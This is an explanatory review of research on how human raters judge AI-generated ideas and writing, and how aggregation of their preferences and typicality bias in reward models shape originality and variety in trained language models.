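The study can't show a preference for feasible ideas, because nobody rated feasibility. The price limit had excluded most products that would be hard to make, and customers have little reason to care about the manufacturer's difficulties.

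The GPT-4 version tested dates from March 2023, so its lead over the students does not show how current models would compare. Terwiesch and colleagues also tested models released up to February 2025, but they measured only how varied the ideas were and did not have customers rate them. The weak link between novelty and purchase intent reflects buyers more than GPT-4, so it is more likely than GPT-4's lead to hold for newer models.

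### Business ideas and a bonus for agreeing

For *The Crowdless Future?* (2023), Boussioux, Lane and colleagues ran a contest for business ideas in the "circular economy", which aims to reuse materials instead of throwing them away, and gave GPT-4 the same challenge. Three hundred online raters interested in the subject each judged 13 solutions from a set of 54 by humans and 180 by AI, scoring novelty, environmental value and financial value separately.

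The result resembled the one for student products. Raters scored human solutions higher for novelty (3.51 against 3.39) but AI solutions higher for value, the average of the environmental and financial scores (3.52 against 3.35). The AI lead in value is fairly secure, but the human lead in novelty is less so, because the difference had a p-value of 0.12 when each solution's ratings were averaged into a single score. The researchers' main statistical models gave a much smaller p-value, but they probably overstate the certainty because they allowed for differences between raters and between blocks of solutions but not between individual solutions.

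GPT-4's lower novelty was also partly due to the prompt. When the researchers told it to make each solution different from its previous ones, novelty rose to 3.47, almost the human level, and value stayed the same. Rietzschel's students had likewise chosen more original ideas when told to be original, with little loss of feasibility.

In the published version, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) report that the AI solutions also scored higher for strategic viability and overall quality. The higher overall scores may reflect a preference for practical ideas, but raters who gave every quality equal weight might also have preferred the AI solutions, because the human solutions scored higher for novelty and lower for the other qualities.

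The payment scheme may have influenced the quality ratings too. Raters earned an extra dollar each time their rating of a solution's overall quality matched the most common one. They averaged $6.43, so they matched it about half the time. The bonus was meant to encourage effort, but it also paid raters to predict the most common rating. A rater who loved a strange idea and expected everyone else to dislike it would earn more on average by giving it a low rating. Nobody tested whether raters did this, though a comparison group paid a flat fee would have shown it.

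In both studies people found AI ideas less novel than human ones, whereas Si and colleagues' reviewers found them more novel. The studies generated ideas differently. Si and colleagues' system produced thousands of ideas per topic and discarded near-duplicates, while Terwiesch and colleagues never asked GPT-4 for novelty. Raters may also mistake an old idea for a new one more easily in research, because most people know many products but even a specialist has read only part of the research literature.

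### Which ideas people keep after brainstorming with AI

People who brainstorm with a model have to choose from a list they partly wrote themselves. In *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones*, Komura and Yamada (2026) recruited 165 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had them take turns with GPT-4.1 suggesting ways for a café to increase its sales. They excluded participants who had technical errors, leaving 148. The participant and the model could each contribute 20 short ideas, which went into a grid. An idea placed below another developed the same theme, and an idea in an empty column started a new theme.

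GPT-4.1 mostly developed existing themes for about a third of the participants, mostly started new ones for another third, and did either at random for the rest. Participants then picked the ideas they would "actually want to adopt", about 12 of 40 on average. They picked 7.0 of GPT-4.1's ideas when it mostly developed existing themes and 5.2 when it mostly started new ones. They also trusted it more when it developed existing themes, perhaps because they could see what it was doing. In that group, 8% found its behaviour unclear, compared with 28% in the group where it mostly started new themes.

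Komura and Yamada then tested what distinguished the ideas people kept from the rest of the 5,848. Among the content features, the most important was an idea's average similarity to the others in its session, which they measured with text vectors, as Bao and colleagues did for scientific hypotheses. Each standard deviation of additional similarity multiplied an idea's odds of selection by 1.35. Longer ideas also did slightly better (odds ratio 1.15). Whether the person or GPT-4.1 had written the idea made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01).

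Komura and Yamada conclude that people tend to pass over extremely novel ideas, partly because an idea's similarity to its least similar neighbour had an odds ratio of 0.82. But a ratio below 1 suggests the opposite, because it means that an idea was more likely to be kept if at least one other idea was very unlike it, with the other measures held constant. The model contained four overlapping measures of similarity, so it's safer not to interpret any of them alone. The general tendency to keep ideas that resemble others seems more believable.

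Even that tendency may not be a preference for familiar ideas. A participant who likes loyalty cards may suggest three versions of one and keep them all. The three ideas would then resemble each other because the participant liked loyalty cards to begin with.

Ideas near the top left of the grid also did better. Komura and Yamada attribute this to where people look, but the selection screen didn't show the grid. GPT-4.1 filled the grid from the left or from the top, so ideas in that corner were often early ones. People may have remembered those better or thought of the most useful ones first.

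Nobody scored the ideas for originality or feasibility, so the study can't show whether participants preferred the easy ones. But it suggests that a model can get more of its ideas adopted by building on ideas already on the list.

### Ideas judged one at a time

A customer who likes a desk organiser doesn't know that the same model has proposed dozens of others. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newer models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested, repeatedly proposed desk organisers. GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students', with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students. At least 80% of this gap remained after a language model rewrote all the ideas, so it came mostly from the content rather than the wording.

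In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers access to AI-generated ideas. Evaluators found the resulting stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another than stories by people working alone. A reader can find a plot fresh without knowing that the model has given the same one to other writers.

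Better judgement can't correct this form of apparent novelty, because a rater who sees one story at a time lacks the information to detect it. A pairwise comparison hardly helps if the two stories come from different prompts.

### What professional writers mark as creative

The professional writers in the study by Saakyan and colleagues worked much more closely with the text than most raters do. They read 50 passages of fiction from *The New Yorker* and 50 by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The models were given a one-sentence summary of a human passage and asked to imitate its author, who was named. The writers judged each highlighted expression's sense, novelty and fit with its context ("pragmaticality"), and had to justify every expression they marked as novel. Including a small follow-up on newer models, the study collected 8,618 judgements of 2,783 expressions.

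Only 5% of the writers' judgements that marked an expression as novel also marked it as out of place. Fitting the context in fiction is roughly equivalent to usefulness in a product, and the writers seem to have required it before calling an expression novel, rather than trading it off against novelty.

Expressions with rare word sequences were more likely to count as creative, though most of them didn't. In human writing, rarer wording was no more or less likely to fit its context, but each standard deviation increase in rarity cut the odds that an expression fitted by about 38% in OLMo-2's writing and about 16% in OLMo's. One likely reason is that a good novelist chooses an odd phrase for a purpose, which a model may not have.

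Someone who distrusts unusual phrases in AI text may therefore be judging sensibly. A preference for familiar wording is typicality bias only if quality is otherwise equal, and in these models' writing it wasn't. Studies of the bias need to check whether the less predictable text is worse, because otherwise a sensible preference for predictable text will look like bias.

The follow-up covered GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, two models from 2025. For both, the odds that a writer found an expression creative were about half those for human text, similar to the result for the older open models. In one GPT-5 passage, a character says blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase one writer judged out of place. Rarer wording again tended to fit less well in the models' text, but this could easily be chance because there were only five passages from each model.

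### Expert and crowd preferences

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether novelty and fit predict which of two whole passages people prefer. They used GPT-5 to count the novel expressions and the expressions that fit badly in each passage, then compared the counts with 450 preferences from expert writers and 450 from a crowd. The experts had chosen between imitations of famous authors written by trained writers and by language models. The crowd's preferences came from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

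| One standard deviation more of | Odds that experts prefer the passage | Odds that the crowd prefers the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Novel expressions | × 1.88 | × 1.24 |
| Badly fitting expressions | × 0.95 | × 0.77 |

Novelty had a statistically significant effect on experts, but bad fit did not. For the crowd, bad fit had a significant effect, and the effect of novelty narrowly missed the usual threshold. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that experts and crowds may reward different things.

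The evidence for that difference is weak. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The published estimates and standard errors put the gap between experts and the crowd at about 1.5 standard errors for novelty and about 0.8 for bad fit, both within the range expected by chance.

GPT-5 was also poor at judging fit. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the writers' marked expressions a model finds with the share of its own picks that are right, GPT-5 scored about 41 for novel expressions and 13.5 for badly fitting ones. Random selection scored about 10 and 2. Professional writers presumably mind sentences that don't make sense in context, so it is more likely that GPT-5 missed what bothered them.

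The two groups also compared different texts. The experts chose between a human passage and an AI passage, so if they preferred human writing for some other reason, any feature more common in human writing would still have predicted their choices. The crowd chose between two AI texts, which ruled out this problem. Only a study that gives both groups the same pairs could show whether their choices differed because of the raters or the texts.

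### Knowing that a machine wrote it

The product raters didn't know which ideas came from GPT-4. Telling people might change their ratings. Researchers can test this by showing different people the same text with different authorship labels.

In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline compared advertisements and campaign messages by professionals and by GPT-4. When the texts weren't labeled by source, people preferred the AI texts. Labels narrowed the gap but didn't reverse it, mainly because people rated a text higher when they knew that an expert had written it. Knowing that AI was involved made little difference.

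An AI label seems to lower ratings of creative writing more than ratings of advertisements. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found in a long series of experiments that people rated creative writing somewhat lower when they believed AI had written it. Readers may care whether somebody meant what a poem says, which they seldom ask of an advertisement. Runco's proposed criteria of authenticity and intentionality become relevant once the text is labeled.

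In the café experiment, participants who had just taken turns with GPT-4.1 kept its ideas about as readily as their own, even though they could probably recognize many of their own. The comparison is rough because the labels were not assigned at random and the ideas were short tips for a café rather than poems.

A penalty for AI authorship doesn't always affect training. If two AI texts in a comparison each lose half a point of perceived quality, the penalty cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. It doesn't cancel when developers compare human texts with AI texts, or when a rater suspects that only one of the two texts is AI-generated. In those cases, a reward model could learn to favour whatever makes a text look human.

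### Who supplies the labels

If the differences between experts and crowd in the fiction study were real, they would affect training directly. For two passages that differ only by one standard deviation in novel expressions, the estimates imply that experts would choose the more novel one about 65% of the time and the crowd about 55%. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score the more novel passage 0.63 higher if trained on the experts' labels, but only 0.21 higher if trained on the crowd's. With the smaller gap, length, polish or anything else the crowd likes could more easily outweigh novelty.

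Customers are the best judges of whether they would buy something, but they are poor judges of whether it is new. The panel rating the novelty of student products compared the ideas with products its members had seen, so an old product that had never sold well might have seemed original. An engineer or patent examiner would be more likely to recognize it, though specialists can overlook copied ideas too, as Gupta and Pruthi found with research proposals.

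In most of these studies, different types of raters also answered different questions. The student-age panel decided what to buy, the circular-economy raters tried to match a consensus on quality, and the professional writers looked for fresh expressions that worked. None of the comparisons shows that crowd workers would be less open to originality than experts given the same question and pay.

Cost will often determine who does the rating. Saakyan and colleagues paid each writer about $100 to annotate ten passages, which took two to three hours. Boussioux and colleagues paid about $18 for ratings of 13 business ideas. The writers did far more detailed work, but a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of comparisons will find it hard to pay for that level of detail.

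## How rater bias enters preference data and reward models

A rater may have several reasons for preferring one AI-generated idea to another, but the developer usually records only which idea the rater chose. The developer then combines the raters' choices, sometimes discards the pairs they disagreed on, and fits a reward model to the rest. Some of these steps pass on the raters' existing biases. Others can make the reward model score an original idea below a competing idea that the raters, on average, liked less.

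### Instructions that leave out originality

Raters usually answer a very general question. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets of user requests with paired model answers, and neither dataset's rating question mentioned originality. For MultiPref, four annotators per pair chose the answer they preferred or marked a tie. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness.

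A rater who is asked to pick the more helpful research idea, and who picks a practical one over an original one, has followed the instructions. Instructions changed what Rietzschel's students chose, so a developer who wants original ideas but asks for helpful ones is collecting judgments of the wrong quality. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, warns that vague instructions can lead annotators to judge a slightly different task, which then looks like a systematic bias.

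Raters also interpret vague instructions differently. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators can share the same values and still disagree about what "helpful" means. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they tend to judge it on whichever quality stands out. The rating of an original but expensive proposal may therefore depend on whether the rater notices the originality or the expense first. A rater with no real opinion may still have to choose, and the developer can't tell that choice from a considered one.

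### From ten opinions to one number

Suppose ten raters score two research ideas from 1 to 9. Four of them give the novel idea 8 and its rival 4. The other six give the novel idea 4 and the rival 5. The novel idea averages 5.6 and the rival 4.6, so it leads by a full point. How much of that lead survives depends on what the developer keeps:

| What the developer keeps | Result for the novel idea |
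|---|---|
| Average scores | ahead by 1.0 point |
| Each rater's choice | loses 40–60, for a reward gap of −0.41 |
| The majority's choice | one loss |
| Only pairs with at least 70% agreement | no record |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(40/60) ≈ −0.41. It uses only the number of raters on each side, so a lead of four points counts the same as a lead of one. A majority vote, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe as standard practice, also discards the 40–60 split and makes the defeat look unanimous. The original public release of HelpSteer2 applied a filter like the one in the last row, leaving out samples on which annotators disagreed strongly.

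The average is not necessarily the better measure. Some people use the ends of a scale freely, so their four points may mean less than someone else's one, and six of the ten raters did prefer the rival. Ignoring how strongly raters prefer an idea can also help a novel one. If four raters had scored the novel idea 4 points below its rival and six had scored it 1 point above, it would have won 60–40 despite a lower average. Pairwise choices work against any idea with a few strong supporters and many mild critics, whether or not it is original.

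The example also assumes that raters always choose the idea they score higher. Real raters waver when two ideas seem nearly equal. Suppose each rater chooses with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their own two scores. The four enthusiasts then pick the novel idea 98% of the time, and the six critics pick it 27% of the time. It wins 55% of comparisons, for a reward gap of +0.22, because the critics only mildly prefer the other idea and so sometimes choose the novel one. If the raters were more decisive, as though every score gap were twice as large, the novel idea would win only 47%. Very consistent raters can therefore give a developer less information about how strongly people feel.

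Even wavering raters don't fully solve the problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that a developer who fits one reward model to a varied group ends up with the preferences of a "mythical user", which may not match anyone's. The paper defines distortion as the highest average satisfaction a model could have achieved divided by the average satisfaction the trained model achieves. If raters pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each contributes only one comparison, every training method has cases where distortion is at least about 2.5. In those cases, people get at most about 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. This is a proven worst case, not a measurement of real preference data. As in the ten-rater example, mild approval from many people can beat enthusiasm from a few, because RLHF without a KL penalty, as the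 paper models it, favours whichever answer wins the largest share of its comparisons.

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found disagreement in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In the samples of these pairs that they read, length was the most frequent cause of disagreement, but aesthetic taste played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 22% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Preferences between responses to creative writing requests often depended on taste.

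Reward models trained on such data gave the two responses in a pair almost as large a score gap when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. For one model, trained to predict the annotators' combined HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in both directions.

### Disagreement over novel ideas

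All this would hurt original ideas in particular if people disagree about them more. Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot reported in 2024 that they do. The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* describes two of their five studies in some detail. In one, they compared 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at the Sundance festival between 2015 and 2022, and opinions varied more widely for the more novel films. In the other, participants rated the novelty of 1,088 business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*. A second group then judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel pitches, and disagreed more about the novel ones. (The remaining studies, according to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*, covered abstract art, unusual sandwiches and people's willingness to invest.)

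Johnson and Proudfoot argue that people share fewer reference points for an unfamiliar idea, so each person relies more on their own knowledge and tastes. They also found that people take mixed reviews as a bad sign and withdraw support. Developers do something similar when they filter out pairs that raters disagree on, though usually to remove noise rather than because they dislike controversy.

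Grant reviewers didn't show the same pattern. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, they gave highly novel proposals lower scores, but the scores were no more spread out. The Sundance audiences included critics and people from the film industry, so the difference may not come from experts sharing more reference points than the public. Perhaps medical researchers agree more about what makes a good study than critics do about what makes a good film. If so, raters of AI-generated stories should disagree over novel work more than raters of AI-generated research proposals.

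Greater disagreement among raters pulls rewards towards the middle, unlike a bias against novelty, which lowers the rewards of novel ideas. Suppose that a conventional idea and a novel one each lead the same rival by 1 point on average, and that raters' opinions follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 point for the conventional idea, 84% of raters prefer it to the rival and its reward lead is 1.67. If the standard deviation is 3 points for the novel idea, only 63% prefer it, its reward lead is 0.53, and a filter requiring 70% agreement drops the comparison. If both ideas were instead 1 point worse than the rival, the greater disagreement would make the novel idea's loss smaller. This effect matters most to a developer who wants only the highest-scoring ideas, because a reward model trained on such choices will tend to rank ideas that everyone quite likes at the top.

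Averaging scores avoids this problem and would have put the novel idea first in the ten-rater example, but it has its own drawbacks. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that science funders typically rely on a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel proposals are less likely to get consistently high scores.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) notes that the same annotator can give identical text different scores on two occasions, and that the problem grows with the difficulty of the task. Early research ideas are abstract and hard to judge. Collecting more ratings will largely average out errors from inconsistent raters, but it won't remove the 40–60 split if raters want different things.

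### A preference for predictable text

So far the raters themselves have had no bias, and the losses came from how the developer handled their answers. Typicality bias starts with the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describe it with a formula for the reward that people's choices imply:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

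Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is how well the answer does its job, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives to that answer. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Predictable text has no advantage when α is zero, but a positive α gives the more predictable of two equally good answers the higher reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues expected a positive value because psychologists have found that people like familiar things and tend to believe text that is easy to read.

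They tested this on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which annotators had scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. To measure how predictable each answer was, they used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to compute its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). They then used a Bradley–Terry regression to estimate how much greater predictability raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score.

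The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival won about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave a slightly lower α of 0.46 to 0.49.

These values can't be used directly in the formula to predict how strongly the bias changes a trained model, because π_ref there is the probability of the whole answer, while the test used an average per token. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.5 in log-probability per token, the average gives the more predictable answer a reward lead of 0.57 × 0.5 ≈ 0.29, or a 57% chance of being preferred. The whole-answer difference is 100, and multiplying that by 0.57 would make the preference practically certain. For answers of this length, the matching α in the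 formula would be about 0.003.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and checked how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one under five smaller base models. The figure ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The lowest figures came from a set of summaries compared by people, and 51.6% is within the range expected by chance for a sample of that size. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in another dataset, so that result isn't evidence about human raters. These checks also didn't adjust for correctness, so the HelpSteer result is much better evidence.

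### What the typicality test leaves open

One of two equally correct answers may be clearer, more complete or closer to what the user asked for, and a good annotator should call it more helpful. This would inflate α if predictable text also tends to be better, which is often true. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work reporting that the quality of generated text falls at both extremes of probability. Very improbable text is often incoherent, so some raters in the HelpSteer test may have been rejecting incoherent text. Very probable text can also be bad, which would lower α.

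The test therefore supports a link between predictability and preference that rated correctness doesn't explain, but only part of that link may be bias. A stricter test would compare two versions of the same answer that other raters had judged equally clear and complete, one worded more predictably than the other. If the link remains, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a reward model that captures people's preferences perfectly will capture this one too, and that collecting more preferences of the same kind doesn't help.

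A positive α is not evidence that raters favour feasible ideas. HelpSteer's annotators judged whether answers were helpful, not how feasible ideas were, and even an infeasible idea, such as building a particle accelerator around the Moon, can be written in very predictable sentences.

It is harder to say whether this effect is evidence of a bias against original ideas, because an unusual idea usually needs some unexpected words. Suppose a proposal has patients listen to recordings of their own footsteps, and a base model assigns "footsteps" a probability about 400 times lower than "music". In a proposal of 150 tokens, this one word lowers the average log-probability by ln(400)/150 ≈ 0.04, which at α = 0.57 cuts the proposal's odds of winning by about 2%. A slightly odd style that lowers the average by 0.5 cuts them by about 25%. The measured effect therefore mostly reflects how a text reads,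 and a single original idea in ordinary prose would be penalized very little.

Bao and colleagues used four base models to calculate how predictable each scientific hypothesis was, given its research question, and compared the results with scientists' novelty ratings. They found little or no correlation. A reward model that favours predictable text therefore won't necessarily penalize hypotheses that scientists consider novel. The risk of penalizing originality is greater for jokes, poems and stories, where much of the originality is in the wording.

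### A reward model trained on scientists' ratings

The reward model that Bao and colleagues trained avoids some of these losses. The scientists had scored each quality separately, so the model could return three rewards instead of one. Bao and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and included each scientist's own hypotheses in the prompt so that the model could learn to predict that scientist's judgement.

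A scientist's five hypotheses make ten possible pairs, but Bao and colleagues used only four of them: the first hypothesis with the second, the second with the third, and so on. When they included pairs whose result followed from the others, the model was right on almost 90% of its training pairs but on fewer than 60% of new ones. They also left out ties. For every pair and every quality, training reduced the loss

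−ln σ(Δ − λm)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, Δ is the model's reward lead for the hypothesis that the scientist scored higher, m is the size of the scientist's preference in points, and λ sets how much that size matters. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With a larger λ, the model has to put a hypothesis further ahead if the scientist preferred it by four points than if they preferred it by one.

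This keeps only some of the information about how strongly a rater felt. For the ten raters above, with λ = 1, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is about −0.35 instead of −0.41, and no other value of λ puts the novel idea ahead. When the model's reward gap is already far from satisfying an enthusiast, an even larger preference adds little to the gradient, so the six mild critics still outweigh the enthusiasts. Training a model to predict the scores themselves would recover the novel idea's full lead of 1.0, but the model would also pick up differences between generous and strict raters, which cancel in a comparison.

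On pairs of hypotheses that it hadn't seen in training, the reward model agreed with scientists more often than the alternatives did:

| Percentage of pairs judged as the scientist did | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on biology ratings | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Reward model trained on social science ratings | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| Three leading general reward models | 47–51 | 50–53 | 51–55 |
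| Three model judges, scoring each hypothesis | 30–43 | 36–41 | 43–55 |
| Three model judges, comparing two directly | 53–61 | 56–59 | 60–61 |

(Bao and colleagues tested the first two on their own fields and the rest on all fields together.)

Models were less accurate in fields with fewer ratings. A model trained only on chemistry ratings was correct about feasibility in 48% of chemistry pairs, while one trained on ratings from all four fields was correct in 59%.

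The three general reward models were trained on people's preferences among chatbot answers, and each gives a single score for quality. On short scientific hypotheses, they favoured feasible ideas over original ones only very slightly. A strong bias would have led them to pick the more novel hypothesis much less than half the time and the more feasible one much more than half. They might behave differently with full proposals, where cost and effort are easier to see.

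The model judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research) did badly for a different reason. They gave most hypotheses similar scores, a little above the middle of the scale. The correlation between their scores and the scientists' was at most 0.35 for every quality. Tied scores counted as mistakes, so a judge that tied 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest would get 30% right. Accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the judges tended to rate the less novel hypothesis higher. The judges improved when Bao and colleagues asked them directly which of two hypotheses was better, but their answers changed with the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question. All three judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

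### How good is 69 percent?

A reward model can't be expected to match scientists every time, because scientists disagree with each other. For comparison, Bao and colleagues measured how consistently reviewers ranked papers, using reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one reviewer scored a paper higher than another reviewer scored a second paper, a different pair of reviewers put the two papers in the same order 61.0% of the time.

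The biology model's 69% doesn't show that it judges ideas better than scientists do, even though it is higher than 61%. Bao and colleagues call 61% a floor. Each ordering compares scores from different people, some stricter than others, which lowers agreement. The reviewers also gave overall scores to finished papers rather than rating the novelty of a hypothesis. A fairer comparison would be how often a colleague from the same field agrees with the author about which of the same two hypotheses is more novel, but nobody collected those ratings.

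The reward model also had an advantage over any outside reviewer because it had access to the author's own hypotheses. New hypotheses that resembled these tended to score lower on novelty and higher on the other two qualities, so a model could beat chance on all three just by measuring resemblance. Bao and colleagues didn't report how well resemblance alone would predict the scores. To the extent that their model relies on it, the model has learned each author's habits as well as their expertise.

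### What separate scores make possible

Separate scores let a developer see why an idea lost. The surgeon in the earlier example gave the footsteps hypothesis 8 for originality, 8 for feasibility and 2 for probability, and gave a more conventional hypothesis 4, 8 and 6. If the surgeon prefers the conventional hypothesis, a single preference label doesn't show whether the surgeon doubted the footsteps hypothesis or disliked its originality. The three scores distinguish these reasons and rule out feasibility, which was rated the same for both.

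Separate ratings also let the developer decide later how much each quality should count. With a weight of 0.4 on originality and 0.6 on probability, the conventional hypothesis scores higher, 5.2 to 4.4. Swapping the weights puts the footsteps hypothesis ahead, 5.6 to 4.8. A company looking for safe improvements and a laboratory looking for long shots could therefore use the same ratings. If raters give only a single preference per pair, they have already chosen the weights, and the laboratory would have to ask them again with a different instruction. In most cases Bao and colleagues' joint model predicted each quality about as well as models trained on that quality alone, though in biology it was about five points worse on probability.

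But scoring each quality separately doesn't correct errors in the scores. A rater who mistakes an old method for a new one will give it a high novelty score, and a rater who dislikes an unfamiliar style may lower all three scores. Separate scoring also takes longer, and someone still has to choose how to weight the scores. If the developer picks the weights that best reproduce the raters' overall preferences, the reward will also reproduce any preference the raters have for feasibility.

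## What biased rewards do to a trained model's ideas

A small bias in a reward model's scores can make a large difference to how often the trained language model proposes each idea.

### How typicality bias concentrates answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe the reward implied by raters' choices as true quality plus a typicality term, α log π_ref(y | x). Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), so the typicality term contributes a factor of

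e^(α log π_ref(y | x) / β) = π_ref(y | x)^(α/β)

Multiplying this by the probability that was already there gives the optimal model:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

(The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.) If raters have no typicality bias, γ is 1 and only quality changes the probabilities. If they have this bias, γ is above 1, which makes probable answers more common and improbable ones rarer.

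Suppose the reference model tells three equally good jokes, A, B and C, 50%, 30% and 20% of the time:

| Penalty strength | γ | A | B | C | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any, without typicality bias | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| β = 2α | 1.5 | 58% | 27% | 15% | 43% |
| β = α | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| β = α/2 | 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 64% |

(Percentages are rounded.)

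With γ = 2, joke C falls from one answer in five to about one in ten, although it's as good as the others. To keep its old odds against A, C would need a true reward higher by α × ln(50/20), or about 0.92 when α is 1. That means about 71% of raters would have to prefer C to A on quality alone.

In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues illustrate it with a model that was asked five times for a coffee joke and gave the same pun about a mugging each time. They argue that typicality matters most for this kind of request, because many jokes are about equally good and the bias toward typical answers determines which one is favored.

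The published α of 0.57 is a per-token estimate, so it can't go directly into this formula. With β at 0.1, it would make the exponent γ 6.7 and leave jokes B and C with about 3% between them. The corresponding α for 200-token answers is about 0.003, which makes γ only about 1.03.

Even an exponent of 1.03 can matter, because the probabilities of long answers differ enormously. In the earlier example of two 200-token answers, 57% of raters would choose the more predictable one. With β at 0.1, the typicality term multiplies the odds that the trained model gives that answer rather than the other by about 17.

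The formula also applies to individual wordings of ideas. Suppose 70% of a model's answers propose idea A, in 140 equally likely wordings, and 30% propose idea B, in only 15. Each wording of A then has a probability of 0.5%, and each wording of B has a probability of 2%. With γ = 2, idea B's share rises to 63% because each of its wordings is more probable. A preference for predictable text can therefore make the rarer idea the more common one.

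### What a feasibility preference does instead

Raters who prefer feasible ideas add a different term to the reward, one that depends on how much work an idea would take. Suppose A, B and C are research ideas with the same starting shares as the jokes, and C is the most feasible. When everything else is equal, raters choose C over either of the others 53.5% of the time, or odds of 1.15 to 1. With β at 0.1, the optimal model multiplies C's odds against the others by 1.15^10, or about 4.

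The shares then change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 31%, 19% and 50%. The chance that two answers match is 38% before and after, so the most common idea changes but the answers are no less varied. If A had been the most feasible idea, its share would have risen to 80% and the chance of a match to 66%. A feasibility preference can therefore reduce variety or leave it unchanged, depending on which ideas are most feasible.

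These calculations assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' odds exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Neither is quite true in practice, so the results are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

### Less variety or less originality?

Variety is how much a model's answers differ from one another, while originality is how much each answer differs from what people already know. A model can list a hundred different ideas that are all familiar, or answer every request with the same original idea.

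*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) makes a related distinction between how far a single output departs from a model's norm and how strongly all the model's outputs converge on that norm. An output that is unusual for the model may still be an old idea. Typicality bias makes outputs more alike and more typical of the reference model. This doesn't necessarily make them less original, because predictability was only weakly related to rated novelty in the hypotheses Bao and colleagues studied.

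Most experiments on mode collapse measure how varied a model's answers are, because a program can compare the answers with one another without searching the literature. The results are weak evidence about whether the model's individual ideas have become less original.

### Where models lose variety

Robert Kirk and colleagues published an influential early comparison in 2024. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

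The most detailed account by stage comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories, and measured variety as the average semantic distance between answers. Three versions of Olmo 3 start from the same base model:

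| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

(All figures are percentages of the base model's variety.)

The Think model lost most of its variety before any preference training. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. The Instruct model started from Think's SFT version and trained on data from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. During DPO, Instruct then lost much of what it had regained. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when variety disappears, but they didn't vary the number of source models while keeping everything else the same.

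Think could still have picked up the effects of raters' biases by imitating the two source models' answers, if those models had learned from biased preferences. Instruct's loss at the DPO stage doesn't isolate the effect of human raters, because its preference data included pairs judged by GPT models.

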